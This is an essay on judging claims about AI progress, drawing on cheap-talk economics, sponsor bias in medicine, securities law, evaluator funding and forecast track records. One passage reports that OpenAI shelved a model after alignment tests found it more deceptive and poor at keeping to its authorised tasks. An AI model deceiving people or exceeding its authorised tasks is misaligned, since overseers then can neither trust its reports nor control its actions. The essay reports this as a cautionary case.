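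People tend not to be suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin showed one player a number, which that player could either reveal truthfully or keep quiet about. The other player guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. The first players revealed high numbers and kept quiet about lower ones, but many of the guessers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Their guesses improved with repeated feedback, which someone reading occasional AI announcements rarely gets.

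### Why secret information seems better

Secrecy can make a claim more impressive. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, reports three experiments on foreign policy. People gave secret information more weight than public information when they recommended a policy. They thought the same government document was of higher quality when the researchers described it as secret. They also judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions were based on secret information.

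Governments often have good reasons to classify documents, so the rule of thumb has some basis. It misleads when the label adds nothing to what the reader already knows about the content. Nobody has shown that the effect is as strong for AI models as for diplomatic papers, but "too dangerous to release" seems likely to prompt the same inference. Observers can guard against it by asking how they would judge the same evidence about a model already on sale. A table of scores from a lab's own tests raises the same questions about versions, attempts and baselines whether or not the model is restricted.

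### Claims that AI is speeding up AI research

The most important claim labs make about their own work is that AI now speeds up the development of better AI. If the effect is large, progress could accelerate sharply. Outsiders usually learn about the effect from interviews and company reports, which can appear to conflict.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company argued that its internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu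 named recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements may be true. Progress may have accelerated in between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing DeepMind's progress with what it would have been without AI. If each advance is harder than the last, AI could contribute a great deal just by keeping progress steady. But if he meant that progress itself had accelerated, the October index should have started to rise faster, and DeepMind could publish the newer figures. Until it does, the October report deserves more weight, because it contains measurements and because a company has less reason to understate its progress than to exaggerate it.

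AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose researchers spend 40 of every 100 hours on coding and AI makes them ten times faster at it. The 40 hours shrink to 4, and the whole job takes 64 hours, which makes the researchers about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours of work would remain, so the researchers could be at most about 1.7 times as fast. An observer who hears that AI has made one task ten times faster should ask how much of the total time that task took.

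OpenAI offered a different sort of evidence on 22 November, when it published a record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 2. OpenAI suggested that many advances in pretraining might come in quick succession as early as 2027.

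METR did not need access to any model to test whether OpenAI's published figures showed pretraining loss falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), it calculated from those figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This was surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing than the last, so loss should have fallen more slowly.

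Even with partial disclosure, METR's calculation depends on OpenAI having reported the losses accurately and kept the test code out of the training data. The cause of a faster fall is also unclear, because better methods devised by people, better methods devised by AI, and more spending could all produce the same curve. The data are good evidence that OpenAI's models improved unusually quickly by this measure, but much weaker evidence that AI was responsible, and the 2027 avalanche is still a forecast.

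### When insiders misjudge their own speed

Even an honest employee may be wrong about how much AI helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment METR ran on this in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

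The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

The programmers had no product to promote and had just done the work themselves. Their mistake is a good reason to doubt surveys like Anthropic's, in which staff estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by about half. But it doesn't show that the true gain was zero, or that staff with newer tools misjudge by as much.

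The 19% slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Critics have often quoted it as if it were a fact about AI in general. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

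METR also warned that its method had stopped working well. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, so the true time saving was likely larger than it measured. METR thought it likely that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but couldn't say by how much. People who still cite the 2025 slowdown to describe current tools are ignoring METR's own assessment.

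### What an observer can ask for

Outsiders can't demand to use a restricted model, but they can ask whether the lab has done any of the following:

- Evaluator access. The lab lets an outside body test the model and publish what it finds. Its report needs the same checks as any other test score, and the observer should also ask who paid for the work. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview was careful and honest, and it still understated the model because the version was an early one.
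- Raw data. Averages hide a great deal, so the lab should publish individual results and the rules for counting them. Garrity could compare Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' because Anthropic had published a list of findings. For a claim about productivity, the equivalent would be task times from a randomised trial.
- Dated commitments. A lab that must keep something secret can publish a hash of it, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, but if anyone later changes a single letter the string no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of flaws they could not yet describe, with a deadline for revealing each one. A hash proves that the text existed, not that the flaw was real, and a lab could publish thousands and reveal only the successes. Anthropic's list guards against this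 by keeping withdrawn entries visible, and Garrity counted 245 of them.
- Later release. A claim about a restricted model becomes easier to test once other people can use it. The public version of Mythos sends security questions to another model, so ordinary users can't test the ability that the dispute was about. In October Anthropic widened access for security professionals who qualify, and they can run the comparison that Epoch AI could not: Mythos against an older model, on the same software, with the same budget.

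## Allowing for what each side stands to gain

Labs usually stand to gain or lose money depending on what outsiders believe about their models, and critics also gain when people agree with them. A motive affects how much weight the speaker's word should carry as evidence. It doesn't show that the claim is false, as many people conclude when they notice a motive, because a speaker can also profit from the truth.

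Suppose an observer gives a claim 30% credence. A speaker with nothing to gain might make the claim in 90% of the cases where it is true and 10% of those where it is false. That likelihood ratio of 9 raises the credence to 79%. A speaker who profits from being believed might make it in 95% of the true cases and 60% of the false ones. The ratio is then about 1.6, and the credence rises only to 40%. A motive moves the ratio towards 1, where the statement is no evidence either way. The ratio drops below 1 only if the speaker makes such claims more readily when they are false, so it is a mistake to believe the opposite of whatever a company says.

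Evidence that has been checked does not need to be discounted because one side stands to gain from it. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had an obvious reason to want good news. That was a reason to be careful about his account of Claude's contribution, but not to doubt the theorem once the proof had passed the Lean checks.

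### What a biased speaker can still convey

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a listener can learn from a biased speaker when claims are free to make and nobody can check them. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

Suppose a lab knows what share of a typical office job its model can do, from 0 to 1, and a listener considers every value equally likely. The listener wants to estimate the share correctly, but the lab wants the estimate to be too high by an amount b, and the listener knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and the value that side wants.

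The lab can't credibly report an exact figure. If the listener believed exact figures, a lab whose model could do 0.40 of the job would report 0.40 + b. The listener would learn to subtract b, and the lab would then add more. But the lab can credibly report which of several ranges the true value lies in, and the listener then guesses the middle of that range.

This works only if no lab would rather claim a different range. A lab whose true value t lies exactly on the break between two ranges must find both claims equally attractive, so its preferred estimate, t + b, has to be halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, simplifies this condition to

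next break = 2 × this break − previous break + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, they fill the line from 0 to 1 when

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L has to be positive, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

For b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so the lab can use at most three. The lowest range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the other two have lengths of about 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the breaks at about 0.13 and 0.47.

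The lab might call its model "useful", "impressive" or "transformative" in the three cases. "Transformative" then covers any model that can do between just under half of the job and all of it. The highest claim has to be this vague, or labs with weaker models would make it too. Suppose a lab's model can do 0.40 of the job and the lab would like people to believe 0.45. Listeners guess 0.30 if it says "impressive" and 0.73 if it says "transformative". The lab says "impressive" because 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than 0.73 is.

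| Bias b | Messages the listener can tell apart | What the highest message covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

When the lab's bias b is 0.25 or more, its claims convey nothing, but with a smaller bias the listener can still learn a good deal. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a formula for the listener's average squared error. With b = 0.05 and three possible messages, the error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 with no information, so even three vague messages remove about four-fifths of it. Because the listener knows the bias and allows for it, the listener's guesses are right on average, though less precise than they would be without the bias.

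In practice nobody knows b, and it changes. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who gains from running a larger division, so she most wants to expand when demand looks strong. That is also when headquarters has the least reason to trust her account of local conditions. By the same reasoning, a lab's general statements about its progress should carry the least weight just before it sells shares.

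A lab may also want people's estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth. Its praise then conveys nothing, but its comparisons can still be informative. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, because the seller earns the same from either. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both of them gain. So a lab's claim that its model is better at programming than at prose deserves more trust than general praise of the model.

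### When opponents bring out the truth

Speakers who can prove what they say can still mislead by choosing what to show. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a company presenting an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of its technology at a share offering. Even if all three are genuine, the company could still be leaving out bad news.

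*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether an opponent will supply what a seller leaves out, when listeners can verify the evidence. It finds that a shrewd listener who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need an opponent, because they can treat silence as bad news. A listener without that knowledge generally can't rely on competition between interested parties. But competition can make up for the listener's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to show what the other wants to hide.

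In the dispute over Chatbot Arena, researchers from Cohere, a competing developer, had a reason to expose Meta's private testing, and the site's operators had a reason to point out flaws in the researchers' simulation. A reader who followed both sides' arguments could conclude that luck had added perhaps 10 to 20 points to a company's rating.

However, opponents can't reveal facts they don't have. No critic could have said how many problems OpenAI's model had failed to solve until OpenAI disclosed how many it had given the model. And revealing some facts would help none of the parties who know them. Rival labs are quick to point out each other's mistakes, but they all raise money on the expectation that AI will keep improving. A lab that privately saw signs of a general slowdown would have little reason to publish them.

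### How large sponsor bias is in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how far money shifts published findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

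The cancer-drug figures that Goldman cites look much worse, partly because they count unfavourable conclusions. Non-profit studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time and company studies 5%, a ratio of nearly eight. Counting the studies that avoided an unfavourable conclusion instead gives 62% and 95%, a ratio of only about 1.5.

Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of the standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so careless work doesn't explain the bias. But the standard checks can miss other problems, such as a company making a new drug look good by comparing it with too low a dose of an old one. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

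A study's conclusions can diverge from its measurements, as they did in animal experiments on statins, a group of cholesterol drugs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that experiments without industry money measured larger benefits, yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the other 28. A reader with little time should therefore look at the measurements before the conclusion, both in a study and in a lab's announcement.

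Partly independent funding seems to reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. But the two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment.

The right discount for a sponsored study depends on why sponsored studies produce more favourable results. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to 80%. If sponsored studies are favourable 1.27 times as often, they favour about 64% of drugs instead of 50%. If this is only because companies test drugs that are more likely to work, the ratio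 is still 4. But if all the extra favourable results are for drugs that don't work, sponsored studies favour 47% of those drugs. The ratio then falls to 1.7, and a favourable result raises the probability from 50% to only 63%.

Recent studies of AI research measure things other than whether a paper's findings favour its sponsor. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded papers attract more citations and increasingly cite one another, which is a measure of attention. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research into language software, relies on studies of medicine and nutrition for evidence that funding skews results.

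Cochrane's ratios don't carry over to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that analysts can measure bias in medicine because most trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare. No similar set of independent studies exists to compare with a lab's launch scores. The bias in AI could be larger, because labs design and run their own tests without the regulator that drug companies face. But outsiders can repeat many AI tests within days of a model's release, while repeating a drug trial can take years, so exaggerations about public models should not last as long.

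### What pushes labs' claims up or down

Investors valued Anthropic at $83 a share when it listed on 19 November 2026 and sold 980 million shares. At that price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the combined stakes of Amodei and his six co-founders were worth nearly $150 billion. A 1% rise in the share price therefore makes them about $1.5 billion richer. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of shares. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and will struggle to pay for them unless its revenue keeps growing fast.

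To benefit a speaker who owns shares, a claim has to hold up until they can sell. The founders have to keep their shares for up to a year, so they gain little from an exaggeration that outsiders will expose by spring. But other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

OpenAI was competing for investors at the same time. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. Fortune reported that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

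The table lists the main incentives and the direction in which each pushes.

| What a lab wants | Effect on its claims |
|---|---|
| Money from investors | Exaggerates future progress |
| Customers | Exaggerates what products can do and plays down their errors |
| The best researchers | Exaggerates the importance of its work |
| Freedom from regulation | Plays down danger, and sometimes capability |
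| Rules that hurt rivals more | Exaggerates danger |
| Protection from lawsuits | Lists every risk and promises little |

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action. It criticises a 2024 article on AI policy because five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, did not disclose their ties to companies. The motive to avoid regulation is also a slight reason to doubt DeepMind's report that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. The report did nothing to impress investors, but it may have reassured governments that worry about AI improving itself.

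### Are danger warnings marketing?

A lab that says its model could break into almost any computer is certainly also boasting, and critics often say that labs give such warnings to advertise their models. But if the warnings were only advertising, we would not expect people with nothing to sell to share them. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

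If labs' warnings are a sales tactic, they should also be loudest when labs have the most to sell. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus for investors does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. The blogger thezvi read the prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly in order to sound like a normal company. That would be odd if Anthropic thought that frightening investors sold shares. But thezvi thinks AI might kill everyone, and so would probably find most prospectuses too mild.

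Safety is nevertheless part of what Anthropic sells. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. A cautious bank may well prefer a supplier that talks about danger and says it is careful.

Labs do have a marketing motive, but it doesn't apply equally to every claim in a warning. Saying that a model is extremely capable makes the lab look good, so that claim needs the same proof as any other boast. AISI and Epoch AI supplied much of that proof for Claude Mythos Preview. A lab has less reason to make up a claim that it can't reliably control its model, because saying so invites regulation and worries customers.

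### Admissions that cost the speaker something

American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker's own interests that no reasonable person would have made them without believing them. Observers can use the same reasoning to weigh claims from labs and their critics.

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Few companies would invent such a failure while competing for investors, so an observer can largely take OpenAI's word for it.

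The decision to delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety before revenue, because it also made the company look responsible and the delay was short, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in November. A lab might also prefer to blame safety tests if a model is disappointing in other ways.

Some statements that look like admissions are legal precautions. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes another passage, "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". Lawyers include such sentences because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. They would probably have appeared whatever Anthropic's prospects were, so their likelihood ratio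 is close to 1. The financial results in the revised filing are more informative, because Anthropic would not have reported a loss as a precaution. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

### What the law punishes

By definition, cheap talk carries no direct penalty for lying, but some false claims can bring the speaker a fine or a prison sentence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with such cases, which fall between cheap talk and evidence that speakers can withhold but not falsify. For labs, much of the risk of these penalties comes from securities law, which governs what companies tell investors.

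Nisli (2026) explains in *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* that the main US anti-fraud rules forbid misleading statements about anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The rules also apply to private companies, so they cover OpenAI now and covered Anthropic before its listing.

Nisli's main example is Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate and raised over $42 million for it. In April 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of telling investors that AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases unaided. According to its complaint, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled most orders, and engineers secretly processed orders by hand during demonstrations.

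Such cases are rare and the penalties are often small. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) counts no SEC actions over AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September. In one of the three AI cases, the former head of a start-up called GenesisAI agreed to a $50,000 civil penalty and to give up a similar sum. Two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI paid a combined $400,000 in 2024, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026).

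The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, also brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that investor class actions over AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024.

The SEC's cases were mostly about simple facts, such as whether the software or the customers existed. None of those described here involved a frontier lab exaggerating what a real model could do. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose. But the law firm Gesmer Updegrove expects the next cases to be about the companies' finances.

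Vague claims carry much less legal risk. American courts call general optimism "puffery" and hold that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Since 1995, investors have also generally been unable to win damages from a listed company over a forecast that it labelled as one and accompanied with meaningful warnings. Even without those warnings, they have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This protection for forecasts does not cover a company's initial public offering or companies that don't yet report to the SEC. Anthropic's listing has therefore made misstating its results riskier, but has given Amodei more protection when he predicts what AI will do by 2030.

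An observer can compare what a lab's leaders say in interviews with what the company tells the SEC. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Claude had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". Investors could sue if that were false, so it deserves more weight than the same boast on a podcast, though "adoption" leaves some room for interpretation. If a lab's leaders repeat an impressive claim about the present elsewhere but leave it out of the company's filings, the observer should give it little weight.

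### The same questions for critics

Most critics have far less money at stake than a lab's founders, but a modest sum can be a writer's whole income. Someone who sells a newsletter to readers who distrust AI companies may lose subscribers by saying that a lab was right. Marcus writes such a newsletter, has published books on the failings of current AI, and has founded AI companies of his own. LeCun's new company is pursuing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors lose faith in them. Critics with nothing to sell may still want the approval of an audience that expects them to be unimpressed.

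These motives make unsupported claims less credible, whether they come from a critic or a lab, but they don't affect arguments that readers can check. For example, Marcus was right that the Firefox attacks had not been tested against the whole browser with its sandbox, and readers could confirm this without trusting him.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi quotes Marcus as saying there isn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections. Marcus risked nothing by saying so, and the remark should please many of his readers, so it conveys little beyond general doubt. thezvi offered to bet against anyone who would give odds to match such certainty. A critic who accepts has something to lose by exaggerating. For the same reason, the bet between Marcus and Brundage is more informative than most of what either man says about the future.

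Critics also make admissions against their own interests. Bloom, for example, publicly accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its earlier results, but later helped to verify the company's unit distance proof.

Anthropic's listing also allows a new kind of critic to profit. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price, so they gain if they can persuade others that a company has exaggerated. Their motive is as strong as the founders' but opposite, and the fraud rules apply to them too. They closely resemble the opponents Milgrom and Roberts had in mind, because they can afford to look for facts that the company would rather leave out.

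### The same questions for evaluators

Evaluators need both money and access to labs' models. METR is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs have given it free access to models and computing. Epoch AI has relied heavily on grants from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. It has also done paid work for labs, including the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned. British taxpayers fund AISI, but it could test Claude Mythos Preview only because Anthropic agreed.

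These pressures don't all push the same way. An evaluator that embarrasses a lab may find it harder to get early access to its next model, which is a reason to soften criticism. But donors who fear that AI is advancing dangerously fast may be more willing to pay for alarming results, and a government institute can more easily defend its budget if the threat looks serious. Nobody has measured these effects, and an observer shouldn't assume that they cancel out.

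An evaluator gives one useful sign of independence when it publishes results that its funders and the labs would both find unwelcome. METR's 2025 finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down disappointed people selling AI tools and gave no support to people who feared that AI would soon automate research. METR later warned that its follow-up study probably understated how much the tools helped, even though this made its best-known result look out of date. An evaluator whose findings always suit its funders deserves less trust.

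The terms of access matter as much as the funding. Before relying on an evaluator's report, an observer should find out whether the lab could edit, delay or block it. If the lab had that power, the published reports are a selected sample, and even an honest evaluator's work may leave out the worst results.

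## Scoring track records on both sides

Observers who know who pays a speaker have reason to expect bias, but a record of past forecasts shows how far the speaker has been wrong, and in which direction. Goldman thought such records might be the novice's best source of evidence.

Most people judge these records from memory. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) complained that the industry keeps promising vast breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". When ChatGPT arrived, technology leaders suggested that the next few years would bring incredible advances, and two years later they were saying the same thing. The leaders did repeat themselves, but two years is too soon to say that a promise about "the next few years" has failed. To find out whether they were wrong, someone has to record their predictions and check them once enough time has passed.

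### How to keep score

A scorer should collect the predictions before looking up what happened, and take them from a fixed source, such as every newsletter a person sent in a year. Someone who starts from memory will collect the famous hits or blunders. The scorer should record each prediction's original wording, date and any stated confidence, since "may" and "will" are different forecasts. The scorer then drops statements that could not have turned out false and decides what will count as success for the rest.

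If the forecaster gave probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 2.3% chance and another gave it 8.6%. The first scores (1 − 0.023)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.95, and the second scores (1 − 0.086)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.84. Both did badly, since anyone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the event had not happened, both would have scored below 0.01.

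Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the score averages

(q − p)<sup>2</sup> + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for saying q instead of p. For example, a critic who rightly thinks a crash has a 60% chance, but tells an audience 95%, adds 0.12 to their expected score. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can avoid it.

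Easy questions can still make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose someone makes ten real forecasts with an average score of 0.50, then adds 90 forecasts that give near-certain events a 99% chance, and all of those events happen. The average falls to 0.05. Scores can therefore be compared only between people who answered the same questions.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are easy to score. In each of five areas, she named one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. If her percentages are accurate, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she counted two of the easier tasks as done by mid-August and a third as probably done. None of the harder ones was clearly done, although the mathematics paper was arguable. If AI finishes all five easier tasks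 and one harder one by 31 December, her average Brier score will be 0.10. The marking still required some judgement, since the two AI models she asked to help gave different answers about whether an agent had yet organised a child's birthday party.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made the broadest recent comparison. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, revisited his March 2025 article arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, along with forecasts from LEAP, a panel he joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists LEAP's members as over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters with a proven record in earlier tournaments.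 Todd also checked AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own research during 2027.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
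| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and only company leaders had mostly overestimated it. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on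 a benchmark as a small step, though it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

This conclusion suits Todd, whose readers had accused him of believing chief executives' hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own. But he reports an embarrassing one, in which he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027, and other people set the panel's questions in advance. The September FrontierMath score dates from after Epoch AI's corrections, but models had already passed Todd's forecast before the corrections.

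Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who answered a survey about that year. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every job by 2030. This group, which expected very fast progress, predicted the benchmarks about right. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where models reached 80.9%, and 62% on a set of security contests, where models reached 82%. They were far too low on company revenues, forecasting $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion, partly because the survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure. They were too high on public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem when about 0.6% did.

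Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also make predictions of fast progress look more accurate than they are, because benchmark tasks have clear right answers and real work is messier. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 had implied. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, and notes that most forecasters expected this. An observer should therefore score predictions about what AI can do separately from predictions about its economic effects, so that a lab leader who was right about a mathematics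 test gets no credit for it on unemployment.

### Reading "six months" as six to 18

Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders promise in six months will arrive in six to 18 months. He writes that anyone who had assumed this in the past would have "done pretty well".

A strict count makes them look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions, five of which had come due by early September 2026. Four were wrong, including Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, who had bet that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

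These two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true eight months late counts as a miss in the ledger but as a small error under Todd's rule. Amodei's forecast fits the rule for Anthropic's own code, but not for the industry as a whole. Altman was right about the direction of change but early about its size when he wrote in January 2025 that agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year by that September, and in August 2026 the company estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development.

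Musk's forecast is harder to defend, because allowing it more time doesn't settle what "smarter" means. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Musk also put the chance of AI later exceeding all humans at "100%". A 100% forecast that turns out to be wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, so careful forecasters almost never say 100%.

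The ledger's 20% success rate is weak evidence about lab leaders in general. Its compilers say they log "the loudest public predictions", and loud predictions tend to be extreme. The rate also rests on only five predictions, and someone whose predictions came true half the time would still get at most one of five right about 19% of the time.

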